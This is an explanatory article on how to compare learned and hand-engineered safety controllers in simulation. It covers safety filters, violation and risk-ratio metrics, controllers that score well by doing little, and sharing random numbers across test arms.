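# Comparing learned and hand-engineered safety controllers on shared random seeds and disturbances

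## The three controllers and the shared test

Safe control is the part of control engineering concerned with keeping a machine out of harmful states while it does its job, such as keeping a drone away from walls or a car on the road. Traditionally, a designer writes the rules, margins and control laws that provide this protection. Researchers increasingly fit some or all of it to data instead. To test whether learned protection is safer, they often run a learned controller, a hand-engineered one and one with no safety protection in the same simulator under the same random conditions, and count how often the machine enters a harmful state under each.

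### A vehicle, a room and a person

Harwani, Navarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation*, ran a version of this experiment with a commercial stand-up one-wheeled board. The board's closed electronics keep it level. The team replaced the rider with a sliding weight, which makes the board speed up or slow down, and a flywheel, which twists it left or right. In simulation, the board must visit three points in a 5-by-4-metre arena while staying outside a circle of 0.6-metre radius around a person standing there.

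The *plant*, in control engineering, is the physical system under control or a simulated model of it: here the board, its weight and flywheel, and the tyre's contact with the floor. The *controller* is the program that reads the plant's state (position, heading, speed) and issues a command, over and over. A *simulator* computes what the plant does next. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, write one step as

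x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k),

where x_k is the state at step k, u_k the controller's command and d_k the disturbance.

A *disturbance* is anything outside the controller's command that changes the outcome. Wind is the textbook example, but Hsu and colleagues also count motor wear and errors in the model. For the board, the main disturbance is friction. A pulse from the flywheel turns the board only if it overcomes the tyre's grip, which varies from pulse to pulse. After 24 trial pulses on talc-treated wood, Harwani and colleagues estimated a 54% chance that a full-strength pulse turns the board (90% credible interval 24% to 84%). Other agents can also be disturbances. In a hardware test in *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a four-legged robot followed a route of four waypoints while a small drone made random turns towards it. In the model used to train the robot, the drone flew straight at constant speed.

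A computer generates random numbers with a fixed formula that starts from a single number, the *seed*, so the same seed always yields the same sequence. A *scenario* is one complete random draw of the initial state, plant parameters and disturbances. Every run of the board experiment begins with the board at rest and pointing about 40° away from its first goal, so the scenarios differ only in the plant (how well the tyre grips and how strongly the board responds to the weight) and in the noise during the run. Harwani and colleagues drew 500 scenarios and ran every controller on all of them, a technique statisticians call common random numbers. In each scenario, every controller therefore faces the same plant and the same noise.

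A *violation* occurs when the system leaves the set of states that the experimenters declared safe. Here, that means entering the person's circle or leaving the arena. The circle is wider than most people, so a violation need not involve contact. A run can also end without a violation, either because time ran out or because the controller stopped it when the estimated chance of turning the board fell below 10%.

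### How a safety filter works

To avoid the person, the controller has to brake early, because the board cannot stop at once. The weight first has to slide back past its neutral position, which can take several seconds. At a cruising speed of 0.35 metres per second, the team's model gives a stopping distance of 0.53 metres, while a cruder model in which the braking force acts immediately gives 0.13 metres. So while the board drives, the controller keeps computing the stretch of floor that the board would cover if it braked now, and brakes if that stretch runs into the circle or out of the arena.

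This is a simple case of a *safety filter*, a component that sits between the controller pursuing the task and the motors. The filter alters or replaces a command only when the predicted result is unsafe. Hsu and colleagues divide filters into a monitor that makes the prediction, a rule for intervening, and a fallback such as braking. The monitor has to look ahead because the harm comes later than its cause. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues give the example of a car that is steered wrongly for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be too late for any steering to keep it there.

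Some filters switch to the fallback outright. Others make the smallest change that restores safety, and many of these use a *control barrier function*: a function h of the state that is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. The filter then solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where u_nom is the command from the task controller and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose h is the distance in metres to a wall, the command is the speed towards it in metres per second, and α(h) = h. Two metres from the wall the filter allows any speed up to 2; half a metre away it allows 0.5; at the wall it allows none. A request for a speed of 1 passes untouched at the first distance and comes out as 0.5 at the second.

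A designer can write such a function by hand, or a neural network can approximate it. One reason to use a network is that the computation needed to find exactly which states are still recoverable grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a network to estimate recoverability on four models of two-armed robot and tested it on a fifth, where they report fewer collisions with the filter than without it. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a real delivery robot with either of two learned filters completed all ten of its obstacle layouts, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. Ten layouts is a small sample, but the filters had trained only on synthetic data. Hsu and colleagues warned in 2023, however,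 that filters with neural monitors come without guarantees. Tabbara and colleagues cite work that bounds the networks' errors statistically and so recovers guarantees that hold with a stated probability.

### What each arm is for

The experiment compares three controllers, called *arms* as in clinical trials. The nominal controller performs the task with no safety mechanism, or with an idealised model of the plant, and its results show how dangerous the task is without proper protection. The hand-engineered controller gets its safety behaviour from rules, margins or control laws that a designer wrote, even if a computer tuned the gains. Its results show what existing practice achieves. The learned controller is the candidate under test, and its behaviour, or the model it acts on, is fitted to data or simulated experience.

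Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, tested all three controllers in simulations of a lobby, a library and an outdoor area. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal while avoiding fixed obstacles and a walking person. The start points, goals and person's path were the same for each controller. The robot avoided collision in 53.0% of trials without a filter, 91.5% with a hand-designed barrier function, and 86.1% with a learned filter that uses camera images and the robot's speed.

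The results would be misleading if any of the three arms were left out. The learned filter raises the collision-free rate from the nominal controller's 53.0% to 86.1%, so the collision rate falls from 47.0% to 13.9%, a risk ratio of about 0.3. A hand-written rule did even better, which a comparison of only the nominal and learned arms would miss. The nominal arm is needed to tell whether either filter had much effect, since a robot in an easy room might avoid collisions nine times in ten without a filter.

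The comparison also depends on which hand-engineered controller is used. The barrier function that scored 91.5% received the positions of the person and the obstacles from the simulator, though only if they had recently been in the camera's view, so a robot with only a camera could not run it. Yoo and colleagues also tested two earlier filters in the same trials, SAFER-Splat and NeRF-CBF, which apply written barrier conditions to a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. Averaged over all scenes and nominal policies, they avoided collisions in about 73% and 66% of trials. The learned filter trails the first hand-designed filter by five points and leads the other two by 13 and 20, although both of those came from work on static scenes.

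The nominal arm has the same weakness. One off-the-shelf navigation policy avoided collision in 70% of unfiltered trials in the lobby but only 31% in the library, so the danger of the task depends on both the controller and the place. A filter also can't make up for a poor navigation policy. In the lobby, the hand-designed filter raised that policy's collision-free rate to 96%, but the robot reached its goal in only 49% of trials, mostly because it ran out of time.

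### Two meanings of "nominal"

Yoo and colleagues treat the nominal policy as a black box that drives the robot towards its goal but has no safety guarantee of its own. Comparing the robot with and without the filter measures what the filter adds.

The nominal controller of Harwani and colleagues has a braking rule, but it is nominal because it relies on an idealised model in which the floor has no static friction and the brakes act at once. This model gives a stopping distance of 0.13 metres. The team presents the controller as a way to measure, by comparison with the other controllers, how much a wrong model worsens performance, rather than as a serious competitor.

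The nominal controller's violation rate understates how dangerous the room is, because the controller barely gets anywhere. It violated safety in 20.4% of the 500 runs, against 7.2% for the learned controller, but finished its mission in only 1.8%. Of its flywheel pulses, 91% failed to turn the board, and it ran out of time in more than three quarters of the runs. The team also tested a variant that pulses at full strength, accepts a heading error of 20° and keeps the naive braking. That variant finished its mission in 28.6% of runs and violated safety in 67.2%.

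### Between written and learned

The learned controller in the board experiment is mostly a set of hand-written rules (look ahead, brake, detour round the person) that act on models of the board, partly fitted to hardware data. A third controller, which the team calls robust, cut violations to 1.8%. It keeps the rules and the models and adds caution. It plans for the longest stopping distance within an assumed range, updates its estimate of the friction after each pulse, and widens the person's circle when it checks a braking path. The wider radius, in metres, is

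ρ = 0.6 + 0.1 + 2dσ√(d/3),

where d is the stopping distance and σ describes how fast the heading wanders as the board rolls. The 0.6 is the original circle and the 0.1 a margin that the designers picked. The last term is two standard deviations of sideways drift over the braking distance, with σ (15° per square root of a metre) estimated from five trial drives. At cruising speed the worst-case stopping distance is 0.63 metres, which makes the last term about 0.15 and the whole radius about 0.85.

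Both controllers start from the same fitted models, so the gap between 7.2% and 1.8% measures the combined effect of adding hand-set caution and a running update of the friction estimate. That update is itself a kind of learning, so the gap doesn't show that hand engineering beats learning.

Such mixtures are common. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, a simulator for comparing controllers under noise, pushes and changes of mass that an experimenter can repeat exactly. Its controllers range from the linear quadratic regulator, a classical control law calculated from a model, to proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network improves by trial and error against a reward. A predictive controller with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, falls in between.

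| Controller | What a designer wrote | What data or simulated experience supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Linear quadratic regulator (Yuan and colleagues) | Equations of motion, penalties on error and effort | Nothing |
| Robust controller (Harwani and colleagues) | Braking rule, margins, ranges of uncertainty | Friction threshold, size of a turn, heading drift |
| Predictive controller with a Gaussian process (Yuan and colleagues) | Approximate model, constraints | A correction to the model, with its uncertainty |
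| Camera-based filter (Yoo and colleagues) | The barrier rule that labelled the training examples | The whole mapping from images, speed and requested command to safe command |
| Proximal policy optimisation (Yuan and colleagues) | The reward | The whole mapping from measurements to commands |

A design's place in this range affects how much data it needs. Yuan and colleagues found in 2021 that, when balancing a pole on a cart, a reinforcement learner with a learned safety layer needed far more training to stop breaking constraints than the Gaussian-process controller or a barrier function with a learned correction. The last two both start from a physical model. After training, all three kept to the constraints about equally well.

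### Better in the test, safer in use

Judging which controller did better in this test requires knowing the number of violations, the number of scenarios and how much each controller was tuned. The 500 runs don't show whether the same controller would be safer in use, which depends on how closely the simulated board, floor and person resemble real ones. Harwani and colleagues fitted their models to hardware measurements but ran the controllers only in simulation, and they present the violation rates as a comparison of designs, not a forecast for the real board. They also tried a simulated board on which a shifted weight produces steady acceleration instead of a steady speed. On that board, the learned and the robust controller each violated safety in at least 99% of runs.

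## What counts as safer

When the balancing-board team counted violations, it was estimating a probability. Let D be the distribution from which the experimenter draws scenarios. The *violation probability* of a controller c is

p_c = P(c commits at least one violation in a scenario drawn from D),

and the share of test runs with a violation estimates it. To compare a learned controller L with a hand-engineered controller H, the experimenter estimates the difference p_L − p_H. If the difference is negative, the learned controller is safer on D.

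A violation rate means little without the set of safe states, the length of a run and the scenario distribution D. A longer run gives every controller more time to fail, and a different D can change which controller is safer. Suppose the learned controller violates safety in 2% of calm scenarios and 10% of gusty ones, and the hand-engineered controller in 4% and 6%. If 90% of scenarios are calm, the learned controller has the lower overall violation rate, at 2.8% compared with 4.2%. If half are calm, the hand-engineered controller has the lower rate, at 5% compared with 6%.

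### Time, clearance and severity

A violation probability counts a drone that brushes a boundary the same as one that hits a wall. Experimenters therefore also report the share of time spent in unsafe states, the smallest clearance (the shortest distance to the unsafe set during a run, negative if the system enters it), and severity (how deep, fast or harmful the violation was).

Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, measured both time and depth in a simulation of Ringkøbing Fjord, a 290-square-kilometre basin on the Danish west coast. Fourteen gates connect it to the North Sea. The water must stay between 0 and 25 centimetres above a national reference height, because higher water floods homes and lower water dries out nesting sites. Every ten minutes the controller opens no gates, one gate or all fourteen. Human operators make this decision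 today, so the team worked with the Danish Coastal Authority to turn its guidelines into a fixed rule as the hand-engineered baseline. The learned controllers come from reinforcement learning on the simulated fjord.

Both kinds of controller ran on sea and wind records from three 3-day periods in 2018. Only boat arrivals were random, and the figures are averages over 100 simulations.

| Sea | Controller | Time in safe range | Deepest breach | Fish passage open when allowed | Longest boat wait (minutes) | Gate operations |
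|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tide | Baseline | 63.2% | 1 mm | 95.7% | 9.0 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary tide | Learned | 100% | none | 99.1% | 8.9 | 40.3 |
| Low water | Baseline | 82.0% | 2 mm | 99.6% | 9.0 | 36.1 |
| Low water | Learned | 100% | none | 99.5% | 8.8 | 37.4 |
| High water | Baseline | 76.9% | 2 cm | 95.6% | 8.9 | 26.4 |
| High water | Learned | 100% | none | 96.4% | 8.8 | 32.4 |

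The baseline was out of range for the largest share of the time in the ordinary tide, more than a third of the three days, but these breaches were its shallowest, only millimetres deep. Its rule opens all the gates whenever the sea is lower than the fjord and the fjord is above zero, so it drains the water to the limit and slightly past it. Stopping a centimetre higher would probably have prevented these breaches. The high-water breach was twenty times as deep but took up a smaller share of the time.

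The learned controllers earned their perfect score on three sea records, and they had trained on those same records with small random errors added. They could therefore prepare for the coming water levels, while the baseline saw only current readings. The team also trained three controllers for each record and kept the best. The result shows that a controller with a good forecast can keep this model fjord in range, but it is much weaker evidence of how the controllers would perform over a year of unfamiliar weather.

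Two measures can also rank controllers in opposite orders. Chen, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, simulated air taxis on three routes that merge and cross. They separately counted how often two aircraft came within 500 metres and within 150 metres of each other. In heavy traffic, a learned controller that adjusted the aircraft's speeds had 792 of the 500-metre breaches per flight hour, against 467 with no intervention, but about 5% fewer of the 150-metre breaches. The training reward penalised the 150-metre breaches most, and the team says it did not try to minimise the 500-metre ones.

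Chen and colleagues estimated collisions by multiplying the number of closer breaches by a fixed probability, about 1 in 200, that such a breach is a collision, and by a further factor for the onboard collision-avoidance system, which the simulation left out. They estimated the 1 in 200 from runs without any intervention and applied it to every method, so each method's estimated collisions are proportional to its closer breaches. But a controller that slows aircraft down also changes how they meet, so its near misses may be more or less dangerous than the average one.

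Time spent unsafe has a different flaw, because a crash that ends the simulation adds almost nothing to it, while a car that drifts 5 centimetres over a line for ten seconds adds ten seconds. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) deals with this by making failure absorbing, which means a system that fails stays failed for the rest of the run. But the share of unsafe time then depends mainly on how early the crash came, which is seldom of interest. Violation probability is the better measure for crashes. When harm builds up, as with a water level or a temperature, it also matters how long a violation lasts and how far it goes past the limit, and a yes-or-no count discards both.

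Smallest clearance is useful because every run contributes to it, including the safe ones. The learned gate controllers never came closer than 3.5 centimetres to either limit, which gives some idea of how large a model error they could tolerate. An average clearance can mislead, though, because a controller that stays far from obstacles in 98 runs and hits them in two may have a better average than one that always passes close but never hits anything.

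### Scores relative to the nominal arm

A violation probability of 5% may be excellent in a crowded room and poor in an empty one. The *risk ratio* adjusts for this by dividing the probability with a safety system by the probability without it:

RR = p_with / p_without.

A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes nine tenths of the violations, 1 means it makes no difference overall, and anything above 1 means it adds violations. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of ratio for estimated collision rates. Their text describes the inverse ratio, but their reported values divide each method's collision rate by the rate without intervention.

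A related score uses time. Qin, Sun and Fan (2022), in *SABLAS*, define a_1 as the share of time that the evaluated controller stays outside the dangerous states and a_2 as the same share for the nominal controller. The *relative safety rate* is

(a_1 − a_2) / (1 − a_2) = 1 − (1 − a_1) / (1 − a_2).

In the right-hand form, the score is one minus a risk ratio computed from unsafe time. The score is 1 if the evaluated controller is never unsafe and 0 if it is unsafe for as long as the nominal controller. If it is unsafe for longer, the score is negative and has no lower limit.

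Both scores depend on the nominal controller as much as on the controller under test. A controller that is safe 99% of the time has a relative safety rate of 0.9 against a nominal controller that is safe 90% of the time, 0.5 against one that is safe 98% of the time, and −1 against one that is safe 99.5% of the time. If the nominal controller is never unsafe, the formula divides by zero. The same dependence appears in real data. The learned controller of the balancing board has a risk ratio of 0.35 against the team's main nominal controller and 0.11 against the more aggressive variant.

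For this reason, risk ratios aren't comparable between studies that used different nominal controllers. Within one study, dividing the learned controller's ratio by the hand-engineered one's cancels the nominal arm and gives p_L / p_H. If a report gives the violation probability of every arm, readers can compute any of these scores, but they can't recover the probabilities from the scores alone.

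### Violations prevented and violations caused

A safety system can also cause harm. For example, a filter that brakes hard for a pedestrian may stop a robot in the path of a cart the robot would otherwise have avoided. To find such cases, the experimenter runs the nominal controller through the same scenarios without the filter, then sorts the scenarios by their outcomes with and without it.

| | No violation with the system | Violation with the system |
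|---|---|---|
| **Violation without the system** | Prevented | Not prevented |
| **No violation without the system** | Safe either way | Caused |

If P, F and C are the numbers of scenarios with a prevented violation, a violation that the system failed to prevent, and a caused one, then

RR = (F + C) / (F + P).

Filters that behave very differently can have the same risk ratio. Suppose the nominal controller violates safety in 200 of 1,000 scenarios. Filter A prevents 160 of these violations and causes no new ones. Filter B prevents 190 but causes 30 new ones. Both leave 40 violations, so both have a risk ratio of 40/200, or 0.2.

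The split between violations a filter lets through and violations it causes matters outside the test, because experimenters often include a larger share of dangerous scenarios than the machine will meet in use. If only 20 scenarios in 1,000 are dangerous in practice, and each filter behaves as before within the dangerous and harmless groups, filter A lets through 4 violations. Filter B, which removed four fifths of the violations in the test, lets through 1 and causes about 37. That total of 38 is nearly double the 20 violations that would occur with no filter.

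In their air taxi simulations, Chen and colleagues also tested a hand-written rule that slowed an aircraft if the one ahead was too close and sped it up if the one ahead was far away. Without limits on how many aircraft could take off, the rule had risk ratios of 4.4, 4.1 and 2.5 in heavy, medium and light traffic. In heavy traffic, that meant an estimated 908 collisions per 100,000 flight hours, against 206 with no intervention. Even if the rule prevented none of those 206, it caused more than three quarters of the 908. According to the team, aircraft slowed to their minimum speed, blocked the route and had no way left to avoid one another. The rule could change only speed, so this is a failure of one simple design in dense traffic. The rate per flight hour understates the added risk per trip, because aircraft under the rule spent over four minutes longer in the air on average.

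The learned controller's ratio in the same traffic was 0.95, and here we can learn almost nothing from the totals. They would be the same whether the controller prevented 10 collisions per 100,000 hours and caused none, or prevented 150 and caused 140. Only pairing the runs scenario by scenario can distinguish these cases.

In this table, a violation counts as "caused" if it would not have happened in the same scenario without the safety system. If the system makes a robot wait at a door for good reason and the robot then meets a careless cyclist outside, the resulting violation counts as caused, though few engineers would call the wait a mistake. Engineers therefore need to examine individual cases before blaming the filter.

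### Controllers that are safe because they do little

The definitions so far give a perfect score to a robot that never leaves its starting point. It hits no walls, so its violation probability is zero and its relative safety rate is 1. Chen and colleagues came close to this case when they allowed only one aircraft to reach each junction every 200 seconds. Estimated collisions fell to zero without any avoidance in the air, but in heavy traffic the average aircraft waited about 43 minutes on the ground, compared with half a minute without the limit. A looser limit of seven aircraft, combined with the learned controller, gave a risk ratio of 0.003 and a wait of under three minutes.

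The fjord test has the same loophole. In the model, streams bring in nearly 4,000 cubic metres of water a minute in November, enough to raise the fjord by about 2 centimetres a day. The ordinary-tide test began in November with the water no higher than 7.3 centimetres, so a controller that kept every gate shut would have ended the three days at about 13 centimetres, inside the safe range throughout. It would also have had the best possible scores for gate operations and boat waiting, since boats can pass whenever the gates are closed. The only harm would have been to the fish. This controller would have passed only because the test is short, since the fjord would have risen above its upper limit within another week.

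A slow controller can benefit from a short run too, because the run may end before the controller reaches a dangerous situation. Chen and colleagues had to add a penalty for flying time to keep their learned aircraft from flying at minimum speed until the simulation ended. In training, they also removed any aircraft that exceeded its time limit, so it could no longer collide with anything.

Worse, a run can end before a violation that has already become inevitable, as when the wrongly steered car is still on the road but can no longer avoid leaving it. *Safe Value Functions* defines the *viability kernel* as the set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. From any state outside it, the system fails within finite time. If experimenters can compute or approximate this set, they can check whether each timed-out run ended inside it. Otherwise, they can extend the runs and see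 whether the controllers' ranking changes.

A very poor nominal arm can also make a controller look safer than it is. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024), a noisy one-dimensional system has to keep its state x at or above 1. The nominal command is −2.5x, which pulls the state towards 0, into the unsafe region. This is a reasonable test of whether a safety method can overrule a bad command, but the nominal arm is useless as a denominator, because when p_without is close to 1 the risk ratio is nearly equal to p_with. A controller that fails in one run out of five would score about 0.2 and appear to have removed 80% of the danger. In a second version of the test, where the dynamics contain a trap, the proposed method kept its expected probability of safety near 0.8, while every rival's fell to 0. The method clearly outperformed its rivals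 but still had about a one-in-five chance of failure.

### Reporting safety with the task

In all these cases, studies should report task performance along with safety. Qin and colleagues did so in 2022 with a simulated drone among 1,024 others and a simulated ship among 32. They compared their learned controller with three reinforcement learning methods that had safety constraints. Those methods tended to brake near other vehicles and often ran out of time before reaching the goal, so the safer ones completed fewer tasks. The team's own controller scored high on both safety and task completion. The study had no hand-engineered safety controller, so it can't show whether learning was needed.

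Two separate percentages still leave a gap. If 95% of runs have no violation and 90% reach the goal, the share that did both could be anywhere from 85% to 90%, because a robot can clip a bystander and then arrive on time. Mutually exclusive outcomes close the gap. Each run goes into exactly one class:

- violation, whether or not the system later reached its goal
- task completed with no violation
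- deliberate stop with no violation
- time ran out with no violation

The shares add up to 100%, and a controller that does nothing is easy to spot because its last two classes total 100%. Deliberate stops should have their own class because stopping to ask for help is different from wandering until time runs out.

Sometimes the task and the constraints conflict. In Yuan and colleagues' "impossible" test, a simulated quadrotor has to follow a path that runs outside its permitted region, so any controller must give up some accuracy or break the constraints. The predictive controller with a learned model found a compromise between the two, while the reinforcement learner with a safety layer had trouble balancing them. Counting violations without also measuring tracking error would favor a controller that ignored the path.

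Most controllers have a setting that trades safety against other goals, so a single result shows only one of the possible trade-offs. Kristjansen and colleagues trained their gate controllers to minimise a weighted sum of time out of range, boat waiting, gate operations and lost fish passage. In the main experiment, one minute out of range was penalised as heavily as 50,000 gate operations. They then varied the safety weight from 10 to 1,000,000 and trained 50 controllers for each weight and each sea record. Nearly all the violations came from weights below 1,000, and even the worst controller was out of range only about 0.55% of the time. Raising the weight above 1,000 therefore improved safety very little, but it noticeably reduced fish passage and made boats wait longer, in the worst cases over 40 minutes. The team calls the choice of weights political because it depends on how much the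 fjord's owner values preventing floods, protecting fish and keeping boats on time.

The same sweep would make comparisons of learned and hand-engineered controllers more informative. If the learned controller has fewer violations at every level of task completion, it is better whatever the owner's priorities. If the curves cross, which controller is better depends on how much delay or lost work the owner will accept for each violation avoided.

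## Giving every controller the same random disturbances

One controller can have fewer violations than another because it is safer, or because it met calmer wind and better grip. Running more scenarios reduces the influence of luck slowly, since halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs. Common random numbers, which the balancing-board team used, reduce that influence without extra runs, because the experimenter can measure the difference between controllers within each scenario. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, date the technique to the 1950s, when researchers often applied it to systems so simple that reusing one seed was enough. Reusing the seed often isn't enough in a simulator with pedestrians, gusts and robots that can stop.

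### How much sharing saves

Let Y₁ and Y₀ be the outcomes of two controllers in the same scenario. The outcome could be the smallest clearance in metres, or a 1 for a violation and a 0 for none. Over all scenarios the outcomes have standard deviations s₁ and s₀, and r is the correlation between them. The paired difference is D = Y₁ − Y₀, and its distance from its own mean equals Y₁'s distance from its mean minus Y₀'s. Squaring that gives the two squared distances minus twice their product. The average of the product is the covariance, which equals r s₁ s₀, so

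Var(D) = s₁² + s₀² − 2 r s₁ s₀.

The n scenarios are independent of one another, so the mean difference over all of them has variance

(s₁² + s₀² − 2 r s₁ s₀) / n.

If each controller runs on its own separate scenarios, r is 0 and the last term disappears.

When both standard deviations equal s, the variance is 2s²(1 − r)/n. At r = 0.9 this is a tenth of the variance with separate scenarios, so one shared scenario gives as much information about the difference as ten pairs of separate runs. At r = 0 sharing scenarios does not change the variance. A negative r increases the variance, which at r = −0.5 is 1.5 times as large as with separate scenarios.

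Suppose the smallest clearance has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres under both controllers, and one controller truly stays 5 centimetres further away on average. If each controller is tested on its own 100 scenarios, the standard error of the difference is about 7 centimetres, which is larger than the effect. If both are tested on the same 100 scenarios and their clearances have a correlation of r = 0.9, the standard error falls to about 2.2 centimetres, less than half the effect.

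Sharing disturbances saves fewer runs when one controller's outcomes vary much more than the other's, as they may when one of them is the nominal controller. If s₁ is three times s₀ and the correlation is 0.9, one shared scenario is only about as informative as two pairs of separate runs.

The correlation is usually positive because a slippery floor or a crowded room is hard for every controller. It tends to be highest between controllers that are nearly the same, which makes the technique useful for judging small changes. *DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026) used it for simulated teams of robots, some with poor or missing sensors. The method leaves the trained controller unchanged and tries small random changes to how each robot's sensor readings reach it. It keeps a change only if the team scores better over short runs with the same random numbers. In trials with severely mismatched sensors, sharing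 the random numbers contributed to the method's gains in completing a map.

A negative correlation requires an unusual set-up. For example, if one drone always passes a tree on the left and another on the right, a gust from the left pushes the first towards the tree and the second away from it.

How much sharing disturbances helps therefore depends on the system and the measure. Adewunmi and Aickelin (2013), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques*, tried common random numbers and two other techniques on a simulated factory, call centre and warehouse, with ten runs of each. In the factory, common random numbers reduced the variance of the estimate of how busy the machines were more than the other two did. None of the three helped with the estimate of how busy the call-centre staff were. Ten runs is very few for comparing variances, so the details deserve little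 weight.

The paired runs are enough to estimate whether sharing scenarios helped. Sharing does not change how much either controller's outcomes vary on their own, so these runs already provide estimates of s₁, s₀ and r, and the formula gives the variance that separate runs would have had. Adewunmi and Aickelin are therefore too pessimistic when they repeat a textbook warning that the only way to find out is to do the runs again without shared scenarios. With only a few runs, though, the estimate of r will be rough.

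Sharing scenarios does not change the expected difference, because the mean of Y₁ − Y₀ is the mean of Y₁ minus the mean of Y₀, whatever the correlation. It also does not correct the simulator's errors. If the simulated floor grips better than the real one, sharing scenarios gives a narrow interval around the wrong number. Sharing does not make the estimate of either controller's own violation rate more precise, either. Two controllers that share n scenarios are tested in n different situations, while separate runs would have covered 2n, so a rare dangerous situation is less likely to appear.

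### Twenty-two shared seeds

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) measured the reduction in variance in a simulated economy. A government learned by trial and error how to set taxes, while 100 households learned how much to work and save. The government could also pay everyone a basic income in one arm but not in the other. Sharma ran both arms on the same 22 seeds three times, rewarding the government for output (GDP), for equality or for both. The correlation between the arms in output and wealth inequality ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

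The table shows how the basic income affects wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 when every household owns the same amount and close to 1 when one household owns everything.

| Government's goal | Correlation | Estimated change | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.68 | −0.024 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 |
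| Output and equality | 0.96 | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Equality | 0.91 | −0.034 | −0.049 to −0.019 | −0.081 to 0.013 |

Both intervals in each row come from the same 44 runs, and only the calculation differs. An experimenter who shares seeds but analyses the arms as if they were independent loses the added precision. In the second row, the paired interval is less than a quarter as wide as the unpaired one. Matching that precision with independent runs would take roughly 20 times as many. The paired interval excludes zero, so the basic income reduced inequality in this simulated economy, a conclusion the unpaired interval does not support. In the first row, where the correlation was weaker and the estimated effect smaller, both intervals include zero.

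These correlations are a poor guide to what to expect from a test of safety controllers. In Sharma's design, a single seed fixes the starting economy and the randomness in both training and testing. Sharma suggests that much of the correlation comes from training. Training seems to settle into one of a few tax regimes, and the seed largely determines which one, with or without a basic income. For a given seed, the difference between the two arms was typically 6% to 15% of the spread between seeds for output, and 50% to 70% for wealth inequality.

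A hand-engineered controller has no training run, so it can share only the scenario with a learned controller. Variation between the learned controller's training runs therefore stays in the comparison as extra noise.

### How one seed gives two different disturbances

Most simulators take all their random numbers from a single stream, R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on. The seed determines the stream, but the program determines how each number is used, because it takes the next one whenever it needs one. If one controller causes the program to skip a draw, every later number is used for a different purpose than under the other controllers.

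For example, a simulator for a delivery robot might draw a gust of wind at every step, then a wheel slip if the robot is moving. Controller A keeps driving, while Controller B sees a pedestrian and stops at step 2.

| Step | Under controller A | Under controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gust R₁, slip R₂ | Gust R₁, slip R₂ |
| 2 | Gust R₃, slip R₄ | Gust R₃, no slip |
| 3 | Gust R₅, slip R₆ | Gust R₄, no slip |
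| 4 | Gust R₇, slip R₈ | Gust R₅, no slip |

From step 3 on, the two controllers face different disturbances. The random number that gave A a wheel slip at step 2 gives B a gust at step 3. If the experimenter sets the seed only once for a whole batch of scenarios, a run that ends early also shifts the draws for every later scenario, including the starting positions, so the controllers no longer face the same scenarios. Setting a new seed at the start of each scenario prevents this shift between scenarios, but the disturbances can still diverge within one.

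*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same fault in models of epidemics. In its example, the program draws R₁ to determine whether person 1 catches a disease and, if so, R₂ to set the incubation time. A vaccine that protects person 1 removes the second draw, so person 2's infection test uses R₂ instead of R₃. Vaccinating one person can therefore change whether an unrelated person falls ill.

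Misaligned draws don't bias the estimate of each controller's own violation rate, because every draw still comes from the right distribution, but they do weaken the correlation between runs. Klein and colleagues report that two runs with the same seed match until the first difference between them and then quickly lose their correlation. Buffalo and colleagues add that misalignment can even make the correlation negative. Comparing individual runs also becomes misleading. In the epidemic models, sometimes a vaccine that can only help appears to increase disease, and in a safety test a harmless filter can appear to cause a crash that was caused by a different gust.

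### Tying each draw to its event

The oldest remedy is to give each source of randomness its own stream, such as one for gusts and one for wheel slip. In the example above, this gives A and B the same wind at every step, because the program draws one gust per step whatever the robot does. Their wheel slip can still differ, because the program draws slip only when the robot moves. If B stands still from step 2 to step 8 and moves off at step 9, it gets the slip that A had at step 2.

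A complete remedy makes each draw depend on what the draw is for and not on how many came before it. Some generators compute a random number directly from a label, with no memory of earlier calls. The program can then ask for

draw = g(scenario seed, source, time or event),

for example the gust in scenario 17 at step 3. The answer is the same for both controllers and in any order of asking. If the robot has stopped, the program never asks for that step's slip, and nothing else changes. Buffalo and colleagues call this *event-keyed* random numbers. The cost is small. They cite timings in which one such generator took about twice as long as a standard one and another was about 5% faster, not counting the work of building the labels.

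Klein and colleagues reach nearly the same result with ordinary streams. Each kind of decision has its own stream, which the program resets at every time step and then moves forward by a fixed amount. Each simulated person reads a fixed position in the resulting list. In three disease models, this reduced the number of runs needed for a given precision, more than tenfold for some uses. For wind and sensor noise, it is even simpler to draw the whole sequence before the run and store it.

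If a label leaves out the time, the robot gets the same slip at every step of the run. If it includes something the controller can influence, such as the robot's speed, the controllers can again receive different disturbances. Numbering pedestrians in order of appearance fails if one controller's delay changes that order. Some methods of converting uniform random numbers to another distribution use a varying number of them. With such a method, even a correct label can fail unless each uniform number has its own label.

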